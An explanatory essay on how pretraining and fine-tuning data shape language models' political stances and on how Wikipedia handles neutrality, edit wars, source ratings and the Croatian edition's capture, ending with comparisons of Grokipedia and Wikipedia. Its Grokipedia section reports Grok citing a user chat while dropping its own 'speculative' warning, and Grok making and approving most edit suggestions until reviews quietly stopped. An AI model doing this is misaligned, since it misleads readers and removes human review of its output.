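The main evidence on the other side comes from Ceron and colleagues, who found that models' stances correlate with those in their training data. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 in the base version, compared with 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. The base version's stances were weaker than the fine-tuned version's but leaned in the same direction.

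A base model can look almost neutral even when its faint stances correlate strongly with those of its chat version. Suppose the base model scores 0.05, 0.10 and −0.08 on three policies, and its chat version scores 0.5, 1.0 and −0.8. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the base model could easily look neutral in a test of any single policy.

Bladon and Bent's own figures allow this explanation. All six of their near-neutral base models were slightly unfavourable to China, with scores from −0.73 to −0.15. The lowest score means odds of about 2 to 1 against. Perhaps the models absorbed a slight lean from web text that Western companies' post-training strengthened and Alibaba's reversed. The Olmo data can't be used to test this, because Olmo's pretraining and fine-tuning sets lean the same way on all eight policies.

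Preferences from pretraining can also survive a good deal of later training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score an assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. They had the models score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. They found the same difference in the original pretrained models. The Llama model in the state-media experiment likewise kept its slant through fine-tuning on thousands of ordinary examples.

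Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied when different kinds of preference appear in Olmo 3. They asked it to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly, and then asked the same question in everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Strong preferences that persisted after the rewording appeared on 9.8% of questions in the base model and 12.6% after all of post-training. Strong preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of questions. These choices were not political, and some persistent preferences did change during fine-tuning. But the results show that one model can have persistent preferences from pretraining and many new ones from post-training.

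Both sides can be partly right, because pretraining gives a model leanings that may be faint but can last, and post-training can strengthen, hide or reverse them. The evidence doesn't support giving either stage a fixed share of the responsibility. On any one subject, the result probably depends on how many fine-tuning examples address it and how consistently they take a side. Developers can't assume that neutral examples on other subjects will remove a base model's known lean, or that starting with a neutral base model will keep slanted examples from biasing the assistant.

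### The experiment that is still missing

None of the fine-tuning sets in these studies consisted of converted web pages. WildChat consists of chat logs, and models wrote or reworded most of the other data. The main studies of web-derived pairs, including those by Li and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, measured how helpful the assistant became. No published experiment appears to have changed only the source pages of such a dataset and then measured the assistant's stance.

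Three studies come close to testing what one-sided example answers do. The first, *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), trained two Qwen 3 models on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia, and separately on the matching articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's Grok model, keeping the other training settings the same. The choice of encyclopedia changed how much a user's politics affected the model's chance of adopting that user's position in a debate. This is good evidence that the source of the training text can matter, but giving way in a debate is different from slanting an ordinary answer.

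*Small edits, large models* (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 118 Wikipedia sections that animal-welfare advocates had edited and another on 118 control sections, then compared how well each predicted the two kinds of text. This comparison doesn't show what either model would tell a user.

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) matched news reports of the same story from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. It then trained a model to turn the centrist report into the left-leaning one, with the right-leaning report as the rejected answer. The model was a tool for rewriting news, not an assistant, but a developer could adapt the design because matching by story keeps the subject constant while the publisher changes.

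A developer could write 100 questions about rent control that both tenants' groups and landlords' associations answer on their websites. The same software would build three sets of question-and-answer pairs, one from the tenants' pages, one from the landlords' pages and one from an even mixture. After filtering, each set would need the same questions and the same number of pairs, because otherwise the filter could cause differences between the resulting models. The developer would add each set to the same ordinary training data, fine-tune an identical copy of a base model on each combination, and compare the models' answers on rent control and on unrelated subjects. A second version of each set could keep phrases such as "the association says", to test whether attribution reduces the effect.

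The result is hard to predict from existing studies. Web pages are usually less consistently partisan than answers a model wrote on request, and they may make up a much smaller share of the data. But pages from one side may repeat the same claims, and Liu and colleagues' models amplified even moderate imbalances. The experiment could be small, since Graham and colleagues found clear shifts with 50 to 200 examples. A developer who already has a pipeline could try it on one disputed subject before building the full dataset.

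## What Wikipedia's neutrality rule asks and how disputes over it go

Slanted example answers can shift a model's views, so a developer needs a method for handling disputed subjects while building the dataset. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have worked on the same problem since the site began in 2001. They have a written rule for contested subjects, and researchers can study where it works and fails because the site saves every edit and discussion.

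Wikipedia's neutrality also matters more directly to dataset builders because the site shapes their training data. OpenAI used it as one of the examples of good writing for GPT-3's quality filter, and developers have since had language models paraphrase other web pages in its style. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, say that nearly all commercial language models are trained partly on its text.

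### What the rule requires

Wikipedia's neutrality rule is called neutral point of view, or NPOV. In the English edition, articles must cover "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources", and must do so "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Johnson and colleagues, most of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, found a version of this rule in 126 of the more than 300 language editions.

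Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires articles to summarize views impartially, even when those views are one-sided. If reliable sources are overwhelmingly critical of a politician, a neutral article will be critical too. A reader therefore has to compare an article with the sources to tell whether it follows the rule, rather than judge by how positive or negative it sounds.

Editors have to get both tone and due weight right. Tone is about wording, and an editor can get it wrong by stating an opinion as fact or a fact as opinion. Johnson and colleagues give "Scientists believe that the Earth is round" as an example of the second mistake. A pipeline that put "according to" in front of every sentence would make this mistake whenever the sentence stated a fact.

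Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An editor could write about rent control in sober language, cite only studies that landlords' associations paid for, and still break the rule. Software can check tone using the article alone, but checking due weight also requires information about what the article leaves out. According to Johnson and colleagues, most quantitative research on Wikipedia's neutrality examines only tone.

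Wikipedia's neutrality rule doesn't require sources to be neutral. Its editors distinguish a biased source, which represents a particular viewpoint, from an unreliable one, which misrepresents facts. A government website that gives only the official position can still be an excellent source for that position. Likewise, a landlords' association is a reliable source on what it thinks of a rent law. Wikipedia asks editors to name such a source in the text and keep its views in proportion.

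When reliable sources disagree, a Wikipedia article should describe the disagreement without settling it or taking a middle position. Suppose some studies find that a rent law cut the supply of flats by 10% and others find no effect. An article that reported a 5% cut would give a figure that no study had found.

Due weight applies to whole articles and topics, so a passage taken from a balanced article may be one-sided. An article that follows its sources might have three sections on the benefits of a policy and one on its drawbacks. A pipeline like Li and colleagues', which makes a separate answer from the text under each heading, would turn the fourth section into an answer that contains only drawbacks. Editors also move material into separate articles when a page gets too long, so even a complete article may lack some of the material needed for balance. Johnson and colleagues cite research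 that attributes slant in Wikipedia's coverage of American politics mostly to missing content and less to the wording of existing articles.

### Twenty sources and three views

Suppose 20 reliable sources discuss whether a city's rent law reduced the number of flats available to rent. Fourteen conclude that it did (view A), five that it made no difference (view B) and one that it increased the number (view C). Three editors each write a 1,000-word article.

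| Approach | Words on A | Words on B | Words on C | How the article sums up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Due weight | 700 | 250 | 50 | Most studies find that the law reduced the number of flats. Some find no effect, and one finds an increase. |
| Equal space | 333 | 333 | 333 | Researchers disagree about whether the law reduced the number of flats, increased it or had no effect. |
| View A as fact | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | The law reduced the number of flats. |

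The equal-space article gives view C almost seven times its due share, even though it looks fair and contains no false sentence. By word count alone, it is further from due weight than the article that mentions only A, because an editor would have to reassign about 370 of its words rather than 300. The A-only article is worse in tone, because it presents view A as settled when six of the 20 sources dispute it.

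Word counts make the rule look more mechanical than it is. A careful editor would adjust the proportions if six of the 14 sources for A relied on the same survey, or if B's five included the only review of all the evidence. View C might not belong in the article at all. For example, the belief that the Earth is flat has its own Wikipedia article but should get no prominence in the one about the Earth.

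Editors also have to decide which sources are reliable, and even a perfect summary of those sources would repeat their faults. Editors may cite only published material, so Wikipedia's coverage inevitably reflects the biases of the media and academic institutions it draws on, as Yasseri (2025) points out in *Grokipedia*.

Suppose a pipeline turns each of the 20 sources into one question-and-answer pair. The dataset has 14 pairs for A, five for B and one for C, so as a whole it gives each view its due weight. But each answer presents only one view, like the article that states A as fact. A user who asks the trained assistant about the law will probably get view A with no hint of disagreement. This is especially likely because the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments exaggerated the majorities in their training data. To follow Wikipedia's rule, the developer would have to describe the split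 within each answer.

### Wikipedia compared with Britannica

Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, studied how well volunteers handle contested subjects. They compared 3,918 Wikipedia articles on American politics with articles on the same subjects in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, which relies on experts and professional editors. Both sets date from June 2012. Matching the articles by subject meant the researchers could say which set was more slanted without first deciding what the truth was.

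They searched for 1,000 phrases associated with either Democrats or Republicans and used them to calculate each article's slant, which is negative for articles that lean Democratic and positive for those that lean Republican. They defined bias as the absolute value of slant, so a strong lean in either direction counts as high bias.

Wikipedia's articles leaned more Democratic than Britannica's and were more biased. They were also longer, averaging 4,113 words compared with 1,778, which left more room for partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased. Wikipedia was more Democratic than Britannica on civil rights, corporations and government, but more Republican on immigration.

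Articles with more revisions had less bias, and the most heavily revised ones hardly differed from Britannica's. But the improvement was slow. Doubling the revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01 on Greenstein and Zhu's scale, while doubling the length was associated with a rise of about 0.02. The average article had already received 1,924 revisions from 839 contributors, and they conclude that this was not enough to remove its bias.

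These results are better evidence about tone than about due weight. An article with none of the 1,000 phrases presumably counts as neutral even if it omits half the debate, and about two thirds of the Britannica articles had none. Britannica is also a questionable baseline, since its articles leaned Democratic on this measure. Because the study compares different articles at one date, it can't prove that the revisions caused the lower bias.

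A companion study, *Ideological Segregation among Online Collaborators* (Greenstein, Gu and Zhu, 2016), analysed edits by 2.9 million people to 70,305 articles on American politics. It measured each contributor's slant by how far their edits moved articles towards either party's language. Slanted contributors were 8% more likely to edit an article with the opposite slant than one with their own, and their edits became less slanted as they gained experience.

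Part of the 8% may come from how editors' ideology is measured. Anyone who shortens a left-leaning article will tend to delete left-leaning phrases and so look like a right-leaning contributor. Johnson and colleagues note that this way of inferring ideology has not been checked against outside data on editors' preferences.

Greenstein and colleagues also use a simple model to show that a large crowd need not be neutral. Opinions lie on a line from −D, the most Democratic, to R, the most Republican, with 0 as neutral. If contributors come at random from the whole line, their average opinion approaches

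(R − D) / 2

as their number grows. This equals zero only if R and D are equal. If D is 1 and R is 0.6, for example, the average settles at −0.2 however many people take part. Web pages behave in the same way: crawling ten times as many makes the average view more stable but brings it no closer to neutral. Wikipedia's editors can do better than the model because they read an article before changing it and can correct a lean they find there.

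### When editors disagree with each other

If correcting an article depends on people with different views reading it, the mix of its editors should affect its quality. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, tested this on about 233,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics, on a scale from −1 to 1, from how much text the editor had contributed to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They used the variance of these scores to measure how politically mixed an article's editors were. A program developed by Wikimedia researchers sorted the articles into six quality classes, from "stub" to "featured article".

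In all three subjects, articles with a more mixed group of editors were of higher quality, even after the researchers accounted for length, number of edits, number of editors and editors' experience. A one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of being in a higher quality class by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for articles in the other two subjects.

The figure of 19 is for a one-unit increase in variance, the largest the scale allows. That is the difference between editors who all have the same politics and editors split evenly between the two extremes. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would raise the odds of a higher class by about 12%.

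Editors' arguments on the talk pages, where they discuss changes to each Wikipedia article, suggest why a mix of editors might help. Mixed groups argued more but less abusively, focused on fewer subjects, and used more varied language to describe them. They also cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially neutral point of view (NPOV) and the ban on original research. One editor recalled an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality but admitted that it had improved the article.

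Disagreement worked less well when one side was much weaker. Shi and colleagues report that when editors tried on their own to correct articles that a like-minded group maintained, the conflicts were more bitter and often ended in bans.

The study can't show that mixing editors would improve any given article, because volunteers choose what to edit. People willing to work with opponents may be better editors. The political scores were also rough, correlating at only 0.35 with the party preferences of 28 American editors who answered a survey. High quality doesn't guarantee neutrality, since a long, well-sourced article can still give one side too much space.

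### How edit wars end

An edit war is a dispute in which editors repeatedly undo each other's changes. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, searched for such disputes in the English edition as it stood in January 2010. They looked for pairs of editors who had each reverted the other's work, and gave each article a controversy score:

M = E × Σ min(N₁, N₂).

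N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of edits that the two editors in a pair have made to the article. The formula adds up the smaller number from each pair and multiplies the total by E, the number of editors who took part in such reverts. Using the smaller number separates disputes from vandalism. A clash between editors with 500 and 200 edits adds 200 to the sum, while one between an editor with 500 edits and a vandal with one edit adds only 1. The researchers left out the most active pair so that a feud between two people would not count as a wider controversy.

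About 12,000 of the 3.2 million articles, or 0.4%, scored above 1,000, the researchers' threshold for a controversial article. Fewer than 100 scored above a million. A dataset builder could therefore handle most subjects routinely and focus on a small number of disputes.

The most controversial articles differ by language, so finding them takes some care. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) lists Scientology among the most controversial articles in German, unidentified flying objects in French and the football club Club América in Spanish. A translated English list of sensitive subjects would miss some of these.

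Some disputes eventually settle. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* gives the example of the article on the bombing of Dresden, where editors reached agreement after a tense period. The article on Japan has alternated between peace and conflict, and the one on anarchism has never been peaceful. Even articles about settled facts can become contested again. In a sample of 44 such articles, Yasseri and colleagues found that periods of conflict were about 1,300 edits apart on average. They suggest that new editors may keep arriving who dislike the version earlier editors agreed on.

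On the talk pages they read, most of the discussion went back and forth between editors who hardly changed their opinions. Debates usually ended because someone from outside intervened, the participants were exhausted, or one side clearly had more people, and rarely on their merits. In many articles, five pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the controversy score.

This is a much gloomier picture than the one in Shi and colleagues' later study, but Yasseri and colleagues were describing open conflicts, and most of the articles Shi's team studied had probably never had an edit war. Still, an article on a disputed subject may be stable because its editors got tired of arguing, so a developer can't take stability as proof that the article gives each view its due weight.

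One side can also prevail because the other leaves. Steinsson (2024), in *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss*, traced how 63 articles in the English edition changed over time and the disputes behind the changes. In its early years, Wikipedia often lent credence to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Editors who supported such content lost some important early disputes, and over time they gave up or other editors forced them out. Those who stayed interpreted the neutrality rule more strictly, and the encyclopedia became more reliable.

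This complicates the case for mixed groups, because the articles improved as one camp shrank. Perhaps disagreement helps mainly when both sides can support their arguments with reliable sources. But the winners of such disputes also gain influence over what counts as reliable. The losing camp included editors who were more lenient towards conservatism as well as conspiracy theories, so a critic could describe the same history as a political takeover. An editor answering that critic would have to show, article by article, that the sources support the change.

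### The capture of the Croatian edition

In the Croatian-language edition, the editors who left were the ones defending reliable sources. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators, volunteers who can block other editors, controlled the edition from at least 2011 until 2020. The group introduced far-right bias and disinformation. When other editors objected, it reverted their edits or blocked or banned them.

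The group used the appearance of balance in the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement that massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political dissidents during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave known Holocaust deniers' much lower estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' figures. This is the same equal-space mistake as in the rent law example, but here one side had no reliable sources.

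To find out why this happened, Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors of the Croatian edition and of the Serbian one, which largely avoided the same fate. Both editions were attractive targets because each had readers on about four million devices a month and a public that nationalist accounts of history could appeal to.

The two editions differed in how people gained power. One founder of the Serbian edition recalled making anyone who edited for a month an administrator and letting anyone who stayed for two months appoint others. This brought in people with a range of political views. In the Croatian edition, one administrator was for a time practically the only active person who could appoint others. The ruling group made decisions in private chats and gave its allies control of the tool for detecting fake accounts.

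The two editions also differed in their formal rules. The Serbian edition had procedures for removing administrators and a detailed policy on blocking. The Croatian edition had neither, so the group could misuse other rules against its opponents. In one case, an administrator cited the policy against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Serbian editors also had a local Wikimedia organisation, which attracted outside scrutiny.

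The researchers mostly interviewed people who saw the takeover as a threat, and two former administrators who reportedly played key roles did not reply. None of the researchers speaks the language fluently. Their explanation for the takeover is therefore less certain than the fact that it happened, which the Wikimedia Foundation documented in a separate 2021 assessment. By 2020, other volunteers had removed many of the administrators responsible.

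Wikipedia's basic principles, including neutrality, applied to the Croatian edition throughout. A developer who collected its text in 2018 would have gotten the Jasenovac article from a website with an excellent reputation. A quality filter that favors text resembling Wikipedia could not have caught the problem in the article, but comparing it with the English or German version would have revealed it.

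### What a one-pass pipeline lacks

The pipelines described earlier mostly process each page once and separately, so people with opposing views never work on the same text. Wikipedia has one article per subject in each language, so anyone who wants to influence that article has to deal with its other editors. Shi and colleagues think this is an important reason editors with opposing views collaborate there.

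A one-pass pipeline also has little or no revision. A scoring model can reject an answer, but it doesn't usually return it with an objection such as "six of the 20 sources disagree". Greenstein and Zhu's results suggest that even a few rounds of correction might achieve little, although that depends on who makes the corrections. Having the same model revise an answer ten times doesn't add an editor with opposing views, because every pass has the same leanings.

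A developer can easily write due weight into the scoring prompt, but the Croatian case shows why a written rule might not be enough. The person who writes the prompt usually also chooses the scoring model and decides what to discard, and outsiders rarely see the rejected pairs. If the prompt labels one side's arguments "controversial", nobody on that side can appeal.

Readers of the finished answers can't see the editors' disagreements. On Wikipedia, they can open the edit history and the talk page, and warnings mark some contested claims. Yasseri contrasts this with the "illusion of consensus" that language models create when their authoritative-sounding answers hide the range of opinion behind them. A training pair built from a Wikipedia article loses the same information unless the developer stores a link to the version of the article it came from.

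A pipeline avoids some of Wikipedia's difficulties. It doesn't wear out volunteers, and two stubborn editors can't hold up an answer for months. But it applies any mistake in its rules to every page it processes. The easiest improvement would be to group the source pages by question before writing any answers. The model or person writing an answer about the rent law would then have all 20 sources available, the minimum an editor needs to judge due weight.

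## How the choice of sources tilts an encyclopedia

Editors can't give each view its due weight until someone has decided which sources are reliable. Many complaints about Wikipedia's neutrality are really about that decision. The decision can also matter more than any single edit, because an outlet judged unreliable loses its standing in every article that might have cited it.

### How editors decide which sources count

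Editors are supposed to judge whether a source is reliable for the particular claim it supports. If they can't agree, one of them can ask other editors on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum. The biggest disputes go to a formal request for comment, and someone then judges what the participants have agreed. In 2024, about 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, as a source.

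Since 2018, Wikipedia editors have kept a list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, of the results of discussions about sources whose reliability is repeatedly debated. The list has five main ratings: generally reliable, no consensus, generally unreliable, deprecated (editors should almost never cite the source) and blacklisted (the source is on a spam list because of persistent abuse).

Many ratings are conditional. Editors treat the ADL as generally reliable, except on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They accept articles that CNET, a technology site, published before it changed owners in October 2020, but not those from after November 2022, when it began publishing articles written by AI. Ratings also change. In 2010, editors decided that Fox News was biased but generally reliable. By 2024, they considered it generally unreliable on politics and science.

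The list affects which sources editors cite, though it isn't meant to ban or pre-approve any. After a source was deprecated or blacklisted, the median lifespan of a citation to it fell by more than two thirds.

### How removing four newspapers changes an article

In a hypothetical example, ten newspapers have published 100 articles about a city's rent law. Half of the articles mainly report that the law is working (view A), and half that it is failing (view B). In a dispute over crime reporting, Wikipedia's editors discover that two tabloids have invented quotations, and they rate both generally unreliable. A year later, the editors cannot agree on whether two business papers are reliable, so most editors stop using those papers for disputed claims.

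| Newspapers that editors count | Articles for A | Articles for B | Due weight in a 1,000-word article |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 50 | 50 | 500 words on each |
| Without the tabloids | 48 | 32 | 600 words on A, 400 on B |
| Without the tabloids and business papers | 42 | 18 | 700 words on A, 300 on B |

Every editor followed the rule, and neither discussion was about rent. Yet an article that gave the two views equal space, and was neutral at the start, gives view B too much space by the end.

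The table can't show whether the article got better. If the tabloids had also invented their evidence about the rent law, view B had too much space to begin with. If their reporting was bad only on crime, the article has lost accurate evidence. Checking the article for due weight would not settle this, because the check would rely on the same reduced set of newspapers. Some arguments might also vanish, for example if only the business papers had interviewed people who let out a single flat.

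### Which news outlets Wikipedia cites

Yang and Colavizza (2022), in *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia*, measured the politics of the outlets that editors actually cite. They started with more than 29 million citations from the English edition as it stood in May 2020. They then looked up the cited websites in Media Bias Monitor, a database that scores news outlets by the politics of their Facebook followers:

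score = −2a − b + c + 2d,

where a, b, c and d are the shares of followers who are very liberal, liberal, conservative and very conservative. Moderates count as zero. An outlet whose followers are 20% very liberal, 30% liberal, 30% moderate and 20% conservative scores −0.5.

The roughly 4.9 million citations that received a score averaged −0.51, halfway between moderate and liberal. The liberal lean appeared in every broad subject area, including ones where it probably matters little. A citation to a newspaper with liberal readers counts the same whether the article cited reports a football result or an election.

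To test whether editors cite liberal outlets more because those outlets are more accurate, Yang and Colavizza ran a regression using reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that reviews news outlets, and controlled for each article's subject. They concluded that there was no clear relationship between reliability and leaning. Compared with citations to outlets rated "mostly factual", citations to outlets rated "high" were 0.09 more liberal, but those to outlets rated "very high" were 0.16 more conservative. Citations to "mixed" outlets were 0.20 more liberal, and those to "low" outlets were 0.09 more conservative.

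That result counts against a simple version of the accuracy explanation, but it doesn't rule the explanation out. The regression covers only the citations editors chose, not all the reliable reporting they could have cited. If that reporting also averages −0.5, editors who ignored politics would produce the same figure, but if it averages −0.2, they are favouring liberal outlets. Finding that average would require a sample of reliable reports on the same subjects, whether or not Wikipedia cites them.

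The scores also describe an outlet's audience, which can differ from its reporting. The Guardian alone supplies more than half of the citations in the "very liberal" group. Other ratings place the Guardian closer to the centre, as Clayoquot and Bayer note in *Wikipedia's political bias*, a review for the Signpost, a newspaper published by Wikipedia's volunteers. They also point out that the Guardian is free to read, which makes it easier to cite than a paywalled newspaper.

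### The tone around politicians' names

*Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (Rozado, 2024), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American policy institute, examined the text of articles instead of their sources. Rozado took 1,628 politically charged terms from existing lists, mostly names of politicians, judges, journalists and news organisations. He used GPT-3.5 to label the treatment of each term in up to about 200 Wikipedia paragraphs as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1).

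On average, paragraphs were more negative about right-leaning figures than left-leaning ones, a tendency Rozado describes as mild to moderate. It appeared for American presidents, members of Congress, governors and Supreme Court justices, and for prime ministers of Western countries. It did not appear for American think tanks, and it was negligible for British members of parliament. Using existing lists left less room to pick names that would produce a particular result.

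Rozado considered the innocent explanation that right-leaning politicians say more negative things and articles merely quote them. He therefore instructed GPT-3.5 to judge how the text treated the person, which should exclude some of these cases.

More seriously, the study has no baseline for how the cited sources describe the same people, and a neutral article should be as critical as its sources. Suppose paragraphs about one senator average −0.20 and those about another average 0.10, a gap of 0.30. If their sources average −0.25 and 0.05, Wikipedia is 0.05 more positive than its sources about both senators, and the whole gap comes from the sources. If the sources describe both senators equally favorably, Wikipedia's editors created the gap.

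The study can't distinguish between these cases, so it shows a difference in tone but not that editors broke the neutrality rule. Comparing each paragraph with the sources it cites would help, but someone who thinks the sources are the problem would need a baseline from outside Wikipedia. The Signpost (2023) describes an earlier study that used one, comparing Wikipedia's coverage of topics with that of liberal and conservative magazines.

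The same gap affects Rozado's evidence about AI. Rozado calculated how closely each political name was associated with positive and negative words, once from Wikipedia's text and once from an OpenAI model. The two sets of associations were mildly to moderately correlated. OpenAI has trained models on Wikipedia, so it is plausible that Wikipedia had some influence on the model. But newspapers might have influenced both, and Rozado acknowledges that a common cause is possible.

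### The argument over the source list

In *Abolish source blacklists*, Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger calls its perennial sources list "ideologically one-sided" and argues that editors should again be free to cite the outlets it excludes. In February 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, tried to measure the imbalance by comparing Wikipedia's ratings with those of AllSides, a company that places news outlets on a left-right scale. AllSides reports that Wikipedia rated 22 of the 29 right-leaning outlets in the comparison as generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted, and none as generally reliable. The Washington Examiner reports that only 16% of liberal sites were blocked.

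The count of zero depends on who decides what is right-leaning. *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*, an essay from the online magazine Pirate Wires, is just as critical of the list, but it treats the Wall Street Journal as a conservative outlet with the top rating. Its complaints include that editors rate the New York Post generally unreliable but the left-leaning New York Daily News generally reliable, and that they give two Chinese state outlets, China Daily and Xinhua, the milder "no consensus" rating. These examples leave out ratings that point the other way. Editors have deprecated the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and the left-wing site Occupy Democrats.

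*The Right's War on Wikipedia*, a post on The Wikipedian, a blog about the encyclopedia, defends Wikipedia but accepts that the claim of a preference for left-leaning sources "isn't entirely baseless". It objects that the Media Research Center never asked why the ratings differ. If right-leaning outlets publish more false stories or correct fewer of them, a fair standard would produce unequal ratings.

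To make their case, critics would have to show that editors hold right-leaning outlets to a stricter standard. They could compare outlets with different politics but similar records of errors and corrections. The New York Post and the Daily News might make a good pair, but their different ratings are unfair only if their records are similar.

A more useful pair in Yang and Colavizza's data is the Guardian and Fox News. Media Bias/Fact Check rated both "mixed", while Wikipedia's editors consider the Guardian generally reliable and Fox News generally unreliable on politics. This gives critics some support, but the evidence is weak. Media Bias/Fact Check's reviewers may read as few as ten headlines and five stories from an outlet, and two outlets with the same rating can make different kinds of mistakes.

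Defenders would have to show that the ratings follow accuracy equally well on both political sides. A convincing test would be to have people with different politics verify checkable statements from many outlets, with the outlets' names removed. Published reliability scores are weaker evidence, because the people who compile them may lean the same way as Wikipedia's editors. Defenders who say that articles reflect the reliable literature would also have to compare the articles with that literature, including books and journals that no editor has cited.

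Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a fair test found that accurate outlets are mostly liberal. Editors would be right to prefer them for facts, but articles could still leave out arguments that appear mainly in the excluded outlets. A newspaper's poor record on quotations is a good reason to distrust its figures on rent, but a much weaker reason to leave out the people whose views it represents when an article explains what is at stake.

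### Grokipedia, where a model chooses the sources

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Its Grok model writes the articles and selects their citations. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected nearly all of the roughly 885,000 articles available at launch and compared them with English Wikipedia. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, but did this research independently.

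More than half of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. But Grokipedia had about twice as many citations as Wikipedia, and a smaller share of them led to well-rated sites.

| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable on Wikipedia's list | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable on Wikipedia's list | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted on Wikipedia's list | 0.04% | 0.1% |
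| Score of at least 0.6 out of 1 in independent ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

Wikipedia has an advantage in the first three rows because its own editors wrote the list and remove sources that do badly on it. The last row uses scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. By those scores, the share of citations to good sources is 22% lower on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. By Wikipedia's list it is 39% lower, so Wikipedia's own standard makes the difference look larger. Most citations on both sites have no rating.

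Grokipedia cited blacklisted sites more often in articles on disputed subjects. Triedman and Mantzarlis matched 2,056 Grokipedia articles to topics that Wikipedia's editors mark as controversial. About 22% of these articles cited at least one blacklisted site, compared with 5.5% of all Grokipedia articles.

The researchers also found that Grokipedia cited Grok, with 1,050 links to conversations that users had shared publicly. One is cited for a sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. The user had asked Grok for "some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok described part of its answer as speculative. The Grokipedia article presents the claim without that warning.

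Studies differ on whether Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does. Academic sites made up 19 of the 100 websites that Grokipedia cited most, compared with two for Wikipedia. But *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, found that Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources than Wikipedia, both in 1,000 heavily edited articles and in 200 on core topics. These findings can both be true because a ranking of the most-cited websites misses academic work spread over many smaller ones, and because the studies covered different articles.

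Looser rules on sources can have benefits. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) credits the site with finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Correcting its mistakes is harder, however, because readers can only suggest changes. *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reported that Grok was both making and approving most suggestions. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026), an analysis published by Lawfare, found that the reviews then stopped and that more than 13,000 suggestions were still waiting in August.

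### How neutral is Grokipedia?

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reports a July 2026 audit in which four models rated the neutrality of articles about 1,394 members of government from 145 countries, on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to 2 (strongly biased in favour). The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's, which might favour Wikipedia, but 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same when they repeated them without the definition on 100 pairs of articles.

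| Model | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.1% | 89.7% |

On average, the four models found some bias in 39% of their ratings of Grokipedia and 29.7% of their ratings of Wikipedia. Without Claude's ratings, the figures would be about 24% and 18%. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia.

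The models often disagreed about individual articles. Vlahos and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.418 for Wikipedia and 0.375 for Grokipedia, so the models disagreed about 60% as much as they would have by chance. Such ratings are a poor guide to whether any one article is biased. An average over 1,394 articles is more dependable, but it would still contain any bias that all four models share. No people checked the ratings, so a shared bias remains possible.

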